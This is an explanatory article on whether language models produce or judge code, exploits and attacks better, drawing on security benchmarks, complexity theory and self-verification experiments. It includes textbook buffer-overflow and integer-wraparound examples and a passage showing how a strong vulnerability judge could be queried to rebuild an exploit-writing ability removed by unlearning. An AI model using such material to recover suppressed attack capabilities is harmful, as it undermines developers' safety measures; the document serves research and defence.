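# Whether language models are better at producing or at judging code, exploits and attacks

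## The tasks being compared and how they are scored

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge collections of text, including a lot of program code, so they can both write programs and point out faults in them. Generation means producing an output, such as a program or a message, in response to a request. Discrimination means judging something that already exists, such as checking a program for faults. A model that is good at one may not be good at the other. This matters in computer security, where the same model may write software, review it, attack it or defend it.

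"Producing" and "judging" cover many different tasks, as the short function below illustrates. It is written in the programming language C and comes from MITRE's *CWE-120*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses.

```c
void manipulate_string(char *string) {
    char buf[24];
    strcpy(buf, string);
    ...
}
```

The function reserves 24 bytes of memory, named `buf`, and uses `strcpy` to copy the caller's text into it. `strcpy` copies until it reaches the zero byte that marks the end of the text, without checking whether the text fits. `buf` has room for 23 characters and the zero byte, and anything longer overwrites neighbouring memory. The program then often crashes, and at worst, as MITRE notes, an attacker can make it run code of their choosing.

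A mistake of this kind is a vulnerability. One of the many definitions in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, is an "error, flaw, or mistake in computer software" that leads to unintended behaviour. It becomes a security matter when an attacker could use it. A patch is a change that repairs the code, here a line that checks the length before copying. An exploit is input or code that uses the vulnerability to gain something the attacker wants, such as control of the machine. A proof of concept is an input that shows the vulnerability is real, for instance by crashing the program, but it may give the attacker nothing.

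Practitioners use the term "proof of concept" loosely. Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues (2026), in *Oh, what people would do with my knife?*, interviewed 16 people who write proofs of concept, and their work ranged from simple crash demonstrations to fully weaponised exploits. Benchmarks, the standard sets of problems on which researchers test models, define the task more strictly. In *CyberGym*, by Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), the goal is a crash. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, start from there. They give the model an input that already triggers the vulnerability, which they say "is not yet an attack", and give credit only for a working exploit built from it. Two success rates for "proofs of concept" may therefore measure very different skills.

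### Five tasks from one function

| Task | What the model receives | What it must return | How evaluators check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a safe version | A description of what the function should do | Code | Does it work, and is it secure? |
| Judge a given version | The function | "Vulnerable" or "safe" | Comparison with a known label |
| Find the vulnerability | The source code of the whole program | A location, often with a proof of concept | Does the input crash the old version and spare the repaired one? |
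| Write an exploit | The code, often with a proof of concept | Input that gives the attacker control | Does it reach something that only an intruder could reach? |
| Recognise an attack | Incoming input, a message or a record of events | "Attack" or "harmless" | Comparison with a known label |

A safe version must both work and be secure. A function that refuses all input is secure but useless, so evaluators measure the share of working programs that are insecure. On a set of 80 tasks, *SPLASH* (2026) reports a rate of 6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but about a third for coding agents, which are language models that work in steps with tools, such as a terminal, instead of answering once. Even the 24-byte function can be repaired incorrectly. MITRE warns that a standard copying command with a length limit can leave the text without its end marker, and that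 programmers miscount the limit by one.

The function alone may not be enough to judge a given version, although this looks like the easiest of the five tasks. In MITRE's own example, the overflow may occur if an attacker can influence the text. If every caller in the program passes a fixed ten-letter word, the overflow can't occur, but a judge who sees only the function has to guess what the callers pass.

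The attack recogniser works on different material, the input a program receives from outside. CISA's *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), a glossary from the US cybersecurity agency, defines an attack as an attempt to gain unauthorised access or to compromise a system, so failed attempts count. The recogniser must therefore flag these too, whereas an exploit writer earns credit only for an exploit that works. The recogniser must also avoid flagging harmless input, such as a customer's 30-letter surname.

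A crude one-line check for this function could flag any text over 23 characters. It would catch every overflow attempt, but it would also flag the long surname, and it includes nothing about how an exploit works. Few real programs allow such a simple rule. MITRE advises against relying only on a search for malicious inputs, because the search is likely to miss at least one.

Writing the safe version and writing the exploit are both generation, while judging the function and recognising the attack are both discrimination. The claim that models generate better than they judge can therefore refer to any of four pairings, and the results can differ between them. A model could nearly always write the copy safely, call half of all safe functions vulnerable, never produce a working exploit and spot nearly every attack. It would be better at writing safe code than at judging functions, but worse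 at writing exploits than at recognising attacks. The sign of any single "gap" reported for such a model depends on which pairing was used.

### Finding a vulnerability is a search and then a judgement

Finding a vulnerability in a large codebase (the full source code of a program) is neither producing nor judging, because the model must first locate the relevant function. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) contains 920 real vulnerabilities from 139 open-source projects. The median codebase has 613,227 lines in 1,811 files, and the median repair changes 7 lines in one file.

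Asking a model whether each function is safe would be expensive, and because vulnerable functions are rare, even a careful model would raise far more false alarms than true finds. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees language models as promising for narrowing the search from millions of lines to the components most likely to contain a vulnerability. The agents' records fit this description. Shi and colleagues examined 200 runs of Claude Opus 4.5 and found that in the successful ones, the agent typically used targeted text searches to locate the relevant code, worked out what conditions would make it fail, and only then built an input and refined it using feedback. In some failed runs, the agent reached the right region of code but could not trace the path from input to flaw. In others, it ran out of context first because it had loaded large files, or it stopped after a few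 wrong guesses.

The chance of success is thus a product:

P(find) = P(reach the right code) × P(recognise the flaw, once there)

If a hypothetical agent reaches the right function in 30% of its runs and recognises the flaw in 80% of those, it finds the flaw in 24% of all runs. That 24% would be misleading as a measure of judgement, because the model judges decently and fails mostly at search. If the evaluators also require a proof of concept, the 24% is multiplied by the model's success rate at generating one.

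CyberGym asks for an input that triggers a known vulnerability, which a machine can check. Wang and colleagues build each program with a crash detector such as AddressSanitizer, which adds checks around memory operations and stops the program with a report when a check fails. An input succeeds if it sets off the detector in the old version of the program but not in the repaired one. The second condition is meant to tie the crash to the intended vulnerability, but it does so imperfectly. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes inputs that demonstrate a real defect without reproducing the intended one, and notes that a vulnerability description may cover several defects while the patch closes only one path.

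The mismatch between the flaw a model finds and the flaw the benchmark recorded is much larger when the search is open-ended. Claude Opus 4.5 found some vulnerability, proved it with a crash and repaired it without breaking the program's tests in 19.2% of the tasks set by Shi and colleagues. Its repair also stopped the crash that the benchmark had on file in only 7.6% of the tasks. Either result is useful to a defender, but more than half of the successes involve the wrong flaw for a researcher who wants to know whether the model can find, judge and exploit the same one.

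### Sensitivity and specificity

A judge can miss a vulnerable item or flag a safe one, and a single accuracy percentage doesn't show which kind of error it made. Sensitivity is the share of vulnerable items that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of safe items that it leaves unflagged. For attack recognition, the same measures apply to malicious and harmless items.

Suppose a judge is given five vulnerable functions and the repaired version of each, and it flags four of the vulnerable functions and two of the repaired ones. Its sensitivity is 4/5 and its specificity is 3/5.

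| Judge | Vulnerable functions flagged | Safe functions flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 80% | 60% | 7 of 10 |
| Flags everything | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0% | 5 of 10 |
| Flags nothing | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 100% | 5 of 10 |

A judge that flags all code as vulnerable has perfect sensitivity without analysing any of it. A claim that a model "caught every vulnerability" could describe such a judge unless the specificity is also reported. Sensitivity also tends to rise as specificity falls, as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains for medical tests. Telling a model to be more suspicious may raise its sensitivity and lower its specificity without improving its ability to tell vulnerable code from safe code.

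Patched pairs, the vulnerable and repaired versions of the same code, are a good guard against this, because a judge that reacts to the mere presence of a memory copy will give both versions the same verdict and get exactly one right. The label "safe" is less certain than the label "vulnerable". A crash proves a vulnerability, but the lack of a successful exploit does not, as CSET puts it, amount to a mathematical proof of security. In CyberGym, Wang and colleagues found that inputs written by agents exposed 18 patches, across 15 projects, that had not fully fixed the vulnerability. A judge that flagged one of those "repaired" versions as vulnerable would have been right but marked wrong.

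### What a fair comparison needs

If a model writes secure code in 60% of its attempts and judges code correctly in 80%, those figures are very weak evidence that it judges better than it writes.

Judging and writing scores are hard to compare, partly because guessing raises only the judging score. Random guessing gets 50% on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions, whereas random typing produces no working programs. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest at random, it will score k + (1 − k)/2 on average, so a score of 80% means that it knows 60% of the answers. If it also writes working programs for 60% of the writing tasks, then guessing explains the whole 20-point gap, on this crude account of how models guess. The mix of answers matters too. In a test where nine out of ten functions are safe, answering "safe" every time scores 90%.

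The writing and judging tasks also have to match. If they come from different collections, a gap in scores may only reflect which collection is harder. Using the same tasks for both removes that problem, but total scores still don't show how the results overlap. If a model writes safe code for six of ten tasks and judges eight correctly, it may have misjudged anywhere from zero to two of the tasks it wrote safely. There may be two to four tasks that it judged correctly but could not write safely. A claim that models can produce what they cannot judge therefore needs results for each task. It also needs to specify whose code the model judged, because judging its own code and judging someone else's are different tests.

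The help a model gets also affects its score, by more than most of the gaps that people argue about. When Shi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 a proof of concept and the crash report, it repaired 82.3% of the vulnerabilities. With only the codebase, it had to find a vulnerability and prove it before repairing it, and it succeeded in 19.2% of cases, as mentioned above. Budget had a similar effect on the same problems, where Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at the full task in 37.9% of cases with a limit of $10 per task and in 62.6% without a cap.

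Benchmark designers now vary how much help a model gets. At the lowest of CyberGym's four levels, the model gets only the codebase. The higher levels add, in turn, a written description of the vulnerability, the trail of function calls that led to the crash, and the patch. ExploitGym lets researchers include or withhold the description, the triggering input and the patch separately, and by default it withholds the patch. A model given a triggering input and asked to write an exploit starts with evidence that the code is vulnerable, while a model asked to judge a function on its own has to determine whether it is. Differences between scores on these two tasks therefore reflect the amount of help at least as much as ability.

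### Losing one ability and keeping another

These distinctions matter in practice because developers have reason to want a model that can recognise attacks but not write exploits. Automatic exploit writing lowers the skill an attacker needs, while recognition mostly helps defenders. Developers might train exploit writing out of a finished model (unlearning) or leave the relevant material out of its training data (data filtering), but either method works only if recognising attacks doesn't depend on being able to write exploits.

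A convincing test would give the model a triggering input and a large budget, and the model should still fail to write an exploit. If it had only the codebase, it might fail just because it searches badly. Its sensitivity and specificity in recognising attacks should both stay unchanged, because a damaged model that flags everything would pass a test of sensitivity alone.

Defenders who had relied on such a model for exploits would still need another tool. Wang and colleagues point out in ExploitGym that defenders use exploits to assess how severe a vulnerability is and to decide what to patch first. CSET adds that trying to exploit the repaired version helps to check whether the repair worked.

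## What theory says about which task is harder

Checking a finished sudoku takes a minute, while solving it may take an hour. Cases like this support the common intuition that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Computer scientists make this intuition precise using a class of problems called NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" can be proved by a short, concrete example, called a witness, that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly without a witness. Most researchers believe, though nobody has proved, that P and NP differ, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but hard to find.

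Xiao's *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate* illustrates the idea with music. If a small program could tell whether a piece is pleasing, appreciating a piece would mean running that program once, while composing would mean finding a piece that it accepts. By this analogy, a model should judge better than it writes. The analogy fits some security tasks but not others, because they have different logical forms.

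### The logical form of each task

An input x is "bad" for a program P if x makes P do something it must not do, such as write outside its own memory or let an unauthorized person take control.

| Task | Starting material | What the model must establish or produce |
|---|---|---|
| Check an exploit | P and x | This x is bad for P |
| Write an exploit | P | An x that is bad for P |
| Judge P vulnerable | P | At least one x is bad for P |
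| Judge P safe | P | No x is bad for P |
| Write a safe program | A description of the job | A P that does the job and has no bad x |

An exploit, like a sudoku solution, is easier to check than to find. The checker runs the program P on one input, with a time limit in case P never stops, while the writer has to find an input that triggers the flaw. Such an input also proves that P is vulnerable, but no single input can prove that P is safe, so a judge who calls P safe needs an argument that covers every input.

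Writing a safe program may be easier than judging whether one is safe, even though the writer's program must be safe on every input and also work. The writer can choose a simple program whose safety is obvious, while the judge has to assess whatever someone else wrote.

Recognising an attack doesn't fit neatly into the table. Running a known program on an input shows whether the input works against it. But CISA's definition also counts failed attempts, and whether a harmless input was an attempt depends on the sender's purpose, which running the program can't reveal.

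### A multiplication that wraps

The following line of C reserves memory for a list of n integers.

```c
int *a = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

`malloc` reserves the number of bytes given in the brackets, and `sizeof(int)` is the size of one integer, here 4 bytes. If the program uses 32-bit arithmetic without negative numbers, it can represent only whole numbers from 0 to 2^32 − 1. Larger results wrap round to the start, so 2^32 becomes 0.

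Now let n be 2^30 + 1, or 1,073,741,825. Four times that is 2^32 + 4, which wraps to 4. The program reserves 4 bytes, enough for one integer, but continues as if it had room for all n. Anything it writes after the first integer goes into memory it did not reserve for the list.

Checking this n takes one multiplication. Finding it is hardly more work if the line stands alone, because every n from 2^30 upwards wraps, so a random 32-bit guess succeeds three times in four. In a real program, the attacker also has to get such an n past every earlier check, which can make the search much harder.

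In an extreme case, a program might reach the faulty line only if the user enters two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is a certain 600-digit number. Checking a proposed pair is still easy, but finding one may be infeasible, because nobody knows a practical way to factor large numbers of this kind on ordinary computers. Yet a judge can be certain that the program is vulnerable without knowing how to trigger the fault, because a fast test shows whether the 600-digit number is prime, and if it isn't, a suitable pair must exist.

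However, a judge that was right about every program could be used to find witnesses. In binary, n has 32 digits. We can add a line to the program that rejects every n not beginning with 0, and ask the judge whether the edited program is vulnerable. It is, because the values from 2^30 to 2^31 − 1 begin with 0 and still wrap. If we then allow only values that begin with 00, the program is safe, so the second digit must be 1. After 32 such questions, we have every digit of 2^30, the smallest bad value. The method fails on the factoring program because the prime test shows only that some pair exists, not whether one exists with a given first digit.

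If a model's ability to write exploits is removed but it can still judge code well enough, its judgements could help rebuild the missing ability. A filter that recognises incoming attacks helps less, because it labels complete inputs and doesn't answer questions about partly specified ones.

Proving a repaired version safe calls for a different kind of work. The writer might add a guard before the multiplication:

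```c
if (n > 1073741823) return NULL;
int *a = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

The limit on n is 2^30 − 1, so 4n is at most 2^32 − 4, which fits in 32 bits. This argument covers more than a billion permitted values without testing any of them. A programmer who needs only short lists can make it even simpler by rejecting any list with more than 1,000 items.

The judge may be given a guard that looks correct but doesn't work. If its limit is one too high, n = 2^30 gets through and the product wraps to 0. A guard that multiplies first and then checks whether the product exceeds the largest 32-bit number never rejects anything, because the product has already wrapped. Even the correct guard protects only the multiplication, so a judge of the whole program also needs an argument that it writes no more than n integers and another that it handles a failed `malloc`.

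### What Rice's theorem rules out

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that no procedure can correctly decide a non-trivial question about behaviour for every program. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. The theorem applies to whether a program ever writes outside its memory, but not to whether it contains an `if` statement, which is a question about its text.

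No procedure can correctly judge, for every program, whether it is vulnerable. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Given any program Q, we can build a new program that safely simulates Q and then, if Q stops, overflows a memory buffer. The new program is vulnerable exactly when Q stops, so a procedure that correctly judged every program's vulnerability would also tell us whether any program stops.

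In theory, it is easier to show that a program is unsafe than to show that it is safe. Someone with unlimited time could try more and more inputs, running each for longer and longer, and would eventually find a bad one if it existed, but on a safe program the search would never end.

Rice's theorem still allows a proof that a particular program is safe, as with the guarded multiplication. It also allows a tool that flags every program it cannot prove safe. Such a tool would have perfect sensitivity, but it would also raise false alarms on some safe programs.

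Real computers also have finite memory, so the theorem, which assumes unlimited memory, doesn't strictly apply to them. The practical obstacle is the time it takes to test every case. A computer that tests a billion cases per second could try every 32-bit n in about four seconds, but trying every pair of 32-bit numbers would take about 585 years.

Rice's theorem doesn't explain why a language model might judge worse than a person or a conventional tool, because it limits all three equally. It also gives no reason to expect safe programs to be hard to write, since the writer needs only one program with a proof, while the judge in the theorem has to be right about every program.

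### Can training pay for recognition in advance?

Formal language theory compares producing and judging more directly. A formal grammar is a set of rules for building strings of symbols. Generation means applying the rules to produce a string, and recognition means deciding whether the rules could have produced a given string. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (Peyrichou, 2026) surveys the computational complexity of both for strings of length n, from the most restricted grammars to the least restricted.

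| Kind of grammar | Steps to produce some string | Steps to recognise a given string |
|---|---|---|
| Regular (simple patterns) | About n | About n |
| Context-free (nested structures, such as brackets) | n to n^2 | About n^2.37 with the best known method |
| Context-sensitive | About n^3 | No fast method known, and probably none exists |
| Unrestricted | No fixed limit | No method works for every string |

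The n^3 entry is doubtful. It assumes that building a string of n symbols takes at most n steps, because no rule shortens the string. But some context-sensitive rules replace a symbol without lengthening the string, so building the string can take far more than n steps.

Peyrichou argues that generation can become the harder task when a string has to meet an outside requirement, so the table should not be read as showing that generation is always easier. He cites a proof by Chris Brew that building a sentence from a fixed collection of words can be NP-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem in NP, even for context-free grammars whose strings are quick to recognise. A recogniser always has to work on the string it receives, whereas a generator may or may not face such a constraint. By this account, writing an exploit for someone else's program is a much more constrained task than writing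 a safe program of one's own design.

Peyrichou argues that training a language model is itself "a massive act of analysis", so the work of recognition has moved into training, even though trained models seem to generate fluent text easily. His paper is a survey without experiments, and other theoretical results limit this claim.

Some computation can't be moved into training. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the text so far. Suppose it has to write a large number followed by its two prime factors. The easy method is to choose two primes and multiply them, but the model has to write the product first and then factor it. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) discusses this example and shows that such limits remain however the model is trained. *Provable Long-Range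 Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that, if factoring is hard, the outputs of any efficient model of this kind differ almost completely from the correct ones once the numbers are long enough.

This difficulty comes from the order of writing. The task is easy if the model may write the factors first and then insert their product in front of them. Arnon and colleagues add that enough private memory or access to outside resources can also overcome such limits. A model that makes private notes before answering could choose the primes in those notes, so the result applies less to today's agents than to a model that answers at once.

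Being able to check outputs quickly doesn't guarantee that a model can generate the passing ones efficiently. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that, if P and NP differ, there is an efficient model and a quick yes-or-no check for which no efficient token-by-token model can produce exactly those outputs of the first model that pass.

Training can also fail to produce a recogniser even when recognition itself takes little computation. Regular languages are the easiest class in the table, and anyone who knows the rules of one can recognise its strings in a single pass. But *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, no efficient learner can do even slightly better than guessing across all regular languages. This holds even if the learner is given both valid and invalid strings, along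 with information about which symbols could come next. Peyrichou himself ranks learning a grammar from examples as harder than recognising strings with a known grammar, so moving the work into training may increase it.

Successful learning may help with only one of the two tasks. Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1994), in *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions*, distinguish a generator, which produces new examples, from an evaluator, which calculates how probable a given example is. In one of their cases, a hidden machine tosses coins. Each of its outputs is wired to a few of the coins and switches on if at least one of them shows heads. A learner can reconstruct the wiring by watching the outputs, and can then imitate the machine perfectly. But calculating the probability of a given pattern of outputs can be intractable even when the wiring is known. Naor, in *Evaluation May Be Easier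 Than Generation*, found other cases where a learner can acquire an evaluator but not a generator.

Xiao's main theorem shows that if learning to label examples is hard for efficient programs in general, then learning to generate them is hard too, provided that the examples come from an efficient source. For some families of problems, though, generation is easy to learn and labelling is hard. These results concern labels and probabilities rather than security verdicts, but they rule out any general law that a learner with one ability must also have the other.

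The kind of examples in the training data also matters. Suppose a hidden rule allows either all whole numbers or all those above some lower limit, and a learner sees only allowed numbers: 3, −2, 8, −5. It can safely produce 9, 10, 11 and so on, because every rule that fits the examples allows them. But it can't tell whether −1,000 breaks the rule or just hasn't come up yet. One number marked "not allowed" would show that there is a limit. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. With correct examples alone, detecting errors is impossible for most collections of possible rules, although earlier work had shown that generating correct new items is always possible. With labelled errors as well, detection becomes possible, given unlimited time and data.

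A model trained only on unlabelled code would be like the learner who sees only allowed numbers. Real training data can also include patches and catalogues such as MITRE's, which identify faulty code and so act as labelled errors. Peyrichou's claim is therefore a reasonable account of where much of the computation takes place, but it doesn't show that a trained model has learned to recognise what it can produce.

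### Typical programs and worst cases

Most of these results concern the worst case. They show that there is some program, language or family of problems on which every efficient method fails, but not how often it comes up in practice. Rice's theorem, for example, holds whether a judge errs on one ordinary program in a million or on half of them.

A language model learns from code that people wrote, where the same few patterns recur. It may have seen many versions of the guard before `malloc`, and could write a correct one by repeating the pattern, without working through the inequality. It could also judge a guard by its resemblance to familiar ones and be right most of the time, but this would fail on a guard whose limit is off by one, because that guard looks almost identical to the safe version.

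A model writing code can choose a simple, safe program, but it may instead imitate typical code and leave out a safety check, as many programmers do. Whether models are better at writing or judging code depends on how common the safe pattern is, how closely the faulty versions resemble it, and how much of the training data is marked as safe or faulty.

A judge that is accurate on average for typical code may still do badly against attackers, because they can search for unusual inputs that it gets wrong. Even its average accuracy has to be measured by experiment. Experiments are also needed to test the hypothesis that training a model to predict the next token favours generation over judgement, because that is a claim about what models learn in practice.

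## Experiments on producing and judging answers outside security

In 2022, researchers began comparing how well language models produce and judge answers, using summaries, arithmetic, puzzles and trivia. Some experiments found models better at producing answers and others found them better at judging, partly because they measured these abilities differently. For example, a model may pick the better of two of its own answers more often than chance, yet disagree with an answer it has just given.

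### Choosing among a model's own answers

In an early experiment at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, to judge whether a given summary had a flaw, and to write a critique naming the flaw. Each model learned all three tasks together, so any knowledge it used to judge summaries should also have been available when it wrote them.

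To put writing and judging on one scale, the researchers had the model write two answers to the same question. They measured generation by the quality of an average answer, and discrimination by the quality of the answer that the model rated as less likely to be flawed. For critiques, the model criticised both answers, a human rated how serious each valid criticism was, and the researchers measured the quality of the answer with the milder flaw. If a judgement contains no information about quality, the chosen answer will be no better than a random one.

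Choosing by plain verdict and choosing by critique both improved on the average answer, except on tasks that the models couldn't do at all. The models could therefore tell, at least some of the time, when they had written something poor. Recognising a poor answer and explaining what was wrong with it were separate skills. Plain verdicts selected better answers than critiques did on summaries and on puzzles that ask for true-or-false values satisfying a list of logical conditions, while critiques did better on six-digit addition and a reading test. Saunders and colleagues suspect that a judge of summaries may recognise a careless writer's style without knowing what the mistake is, so a correct verdict doesn't prove that the judge found the flaw.

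Human graders decided which summaries were good, and they probably missed some flaws too, since people who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for this kind of comparison. It defines the generation-verification gap as how much a model's outputs improve when the model uses its own judgements to select among them.

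gap(f, g) = J(f[w(u_g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the model that writes the answers, g is the model that judges them, and J is the average score, such as the share of correct answers. The judge gives each answer a rating u_g, and the rule w converts the rating into a weight, in the simplest case 1 to keep the answer and 0 to discard it. The term f[w(u_g)] is the writer's answers after the judge has filtered them. When f and g are the same model, the formula measures how much that model gains from checking its own work.

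Suppose a model gives ten answers to a question, four of them correct, and then keeps five.

| Correct answers among the five kept | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 60% | +20 points |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| 1 | 40% | 20% | −20 points |

The gap is positive if the model keeps correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. If flagging a wrong answer counts as a true positive, this means sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 100%. At exactly 100% the gap is zero, and below that it is negative. A judge that keeps every answer has a gap of zero. So does an excellent judge whose answers are all correct or all wrong, because there are no correct answers to separate from wrong ones.

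A model can have a positive gap even if it judges much less accurately than it writes. For example, suppose 90% of a model's answers are correct and, as a judge, it keeps 70% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. After filtering, 94% of the remaining answers are correct, which is a positive gap of four points, but only 69% of the model's verdicts are right.

A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also divide the gain by the largest gain possible. A model that goes from 40% to 60% gains 20 of a possible 60 points, a relative gap of one third.

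Their experiments covered models of many sizes from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 128 answers to each question. On maths problems, filtering either failed to improve the smallest models' accuracy or reduced it with nearly every method of checking. Filtering helped medium and large models when they reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. With some checking methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used to train the model.

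Sudoku should have favoured judging most clearly, since checking a grid is much easier than filling it. On 288 small puzzles, the version of Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) solved 8.8% at first and 25.8% after filtering. The version with 7 billion gained nothing, since an easy check helps only if the model can carry it out. Song and colleagues suggest that most models had seen maths being checked during training, but not sudoku, though they proposed this after seeing the results and didn't test it.

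On trivia questions, there was almost no gap at any model size. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% of the questions correctly, and filtering changed that by at most 0.3 points. When one model wrote the answers and a different model judged them, a more capable judge increased the gap and a more capable writer reduced it, because a better writer's mistakes are harder to detect.

A model can also train on the answers it keeps, but the advantage soon disappears. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the gap shrank to almost nothing within two or three rounds, and the answers became less varied. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) found similar limits in newer models, using puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth and the solver must work out which.

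The 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 solved 31.0% of these puzzles. Training on answers sorted by its own verdicts raised this to 40.7%, and more elaborate schemes reached 44.8%. Training with true labels reached 53.3%, so the model's own verdicts were a useful but clearly worse substitute. The 12-billion version almost matched the result from true labels, with 52.8% against 53.6%, by repeatedly criticising and revising its answers. The 1-billion version improved only slightly, from 7.8% to 8.4%.

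### Whether a model agrees with itself

In September 2023, ChatGPT gave 15 as the sum of 7 and 8 but answered "False" to the statement "7+8=15". Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) reported this example in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* and built a test of generator-validator consistency. This is how often a model's judgement of an answer agrees with what it was doing when it produced that answer.

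For three of their six tasks, Li and colleagues chose at random whether to ask the model for a right or a wrong answer, then asked it whether that answer was correct. A consistent model approves the answers it gave when asked for a right one and rejects the others. A model that always says "correct" scores about 50% on this test, but would get a perfect score if it were only ever asked for right answers. In the other three tasks, the model chose between two options, and the researchers shuffled their order.

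| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or subtract numbers of up to five digits | 67.7% | 75.6% | 53.9% |
| Change one number in an equation to reach a new total | 66.0% | 62.0% | 50.2% |
| Write in line with an assigned persona | 79.6% | 52.0% | 49.0% |
| Answer trivia questions | 89.6% | 95.3% | 79.9% |
| Rewrite a text in a given style | 92.6% | 94.3% | 74.6% |
| Answer harmful questions harmlessly | – | – | 51.6% |
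| Average | 79.1% | 75.8% | 59.9% |

GPT-4 agreed with itself 75.8% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely by task. It agreed almost always on trivia and style, and hardly more often than chance when it had to keep to a persona.

When a model's judgment conflicts with its own output, either one may be wrong. If a model rewrites a sentence to be funnier and then picks the original as the funnier one, the rewrite may be dull or the model may be bad at judging humour. The output and the judgment can also agree and both be wrong, as when a model writes 7 + 8 = 16 and then approves it.

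Agreement was still useful for filtering training data. Li and colleagues kept only the answers and verdicts that matched, trained the open model Alpaca-30B on them, and repeated the process. This training raised the model's consistency from 60% to about 93%. It also improved the quality of its answers by about 16% and the accuracy of its verdicts by about 6%, without any labels showing which answers were correct.

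Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, ran a similar check on newer models. They asked each model for either a true or a false example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme (an imperfect rhyme), and then asked it in a separate query whether the example was true. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, while o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, did so in under 2%. Reasoning can't fully explain the difference, because o1-mini, another reasoning model, contradicted itself slightly more often than the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3.

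o3-mini was consistent on simple examples but wasn't a good judge in general. In a harder test, the models wrote their own exam questions, answered them (sometimes with a deliberate small error), and then graded the answers. About a third of o3-mini's verdicts differed from the expected ones.

The paper's title refers to Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. Seven models correctly defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed to produce a suitable example 40% of the time and misclassified about 27.5% of the examples they were shown.

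With the rough correction for guessing from the first section, 72.5% correct verdicts correspond to knowing 45% of the answers, which is lower than the 60% success rate at producing examples. Without the correction, judging looks like the easier task. Even the corrected comparison is loose, because the examples for classification and the instructions for production came from different sources.

### Models compared with people

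West, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Generative AI Paradox* that models learn to produce expert-looking work without a matching ability to understand it. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 two versions of each of 13 language tasks, such as continuing a dialogue or summarising an article. In one version the model wrote a response, and in the other it chose the right response from a list. Paid workers did only the choosing version. For human writing, the researchers used reference answers that people had already written for the same datasets, and workers judged whether these were correct. On 10 of the 13 tasks, at least one model beat people at writing but did worse than them at choosing. Both models did so on seven of these.

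This compares models with people, so it does not show that a model judges worse than it generates. For example, a model could write acceptable answers 90% of the time and choose correctly 92% of the time, while people score 80% and 95%. The model would then beat people at writing and trail them at choosing, as the hypothesis predicts, but it would still choose slightly better than it writes.

The same paper's experiments with pictures include a real case of this kind, in which the image generator was less accurate than separate recognition models were at picking out the right picture. West and colleagues still counted the result as support, because they assumed that an average person couldn't produce such pictures at all and because the recognition models scored below people.

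A model's score at choosing the right answer also depends heavily on the wrong options. On XSUM, a collection of articles with summaries, GPT-4 chose the right summary every time when the wrong ones were about something else. When the wrong ones contained subtle mistakes, it chose correctly 19% of the time, while people remained fairly accurate. Patched pairs are therefore a much stricter test than a mixture of unrelated safe and vulnerable functions.

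In another experiment, the models answered questions about text they had just written. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spent years "sketching designs" for a house, then claimed that they had sketched only one design. Both models often made this kind of error, and people answered the same questions more accurately. West and colleagues had no common scale for the quality of a story and the accuracy of an answer about it, so this experiment too shows that the models were weaker than people at answering, but not that they were worse at answering than at writing.

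### The training-objective hypothesis

West and colleagues suggest that the pattern they found may come from training. Training a language model to reproduce text encourages understanding only where it helps with reproduction, so the model may learn to produce things it can't judge. They offer this as a hypothesis to be tested, along with several alternatives. One is that a model has read so many documents that it may be able to reuse a ready-made solution where a person would have to reason.

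Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) test the hypothesis for one kind of knowledge in *The Future of Facts*. They invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a disease that doesn't exist, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. The training text only stated the facts, with no questions about them and no true-or-false verdicts, so a simple version of the hypothesis would predict that the models learn to state the facts before they learn to judge them.

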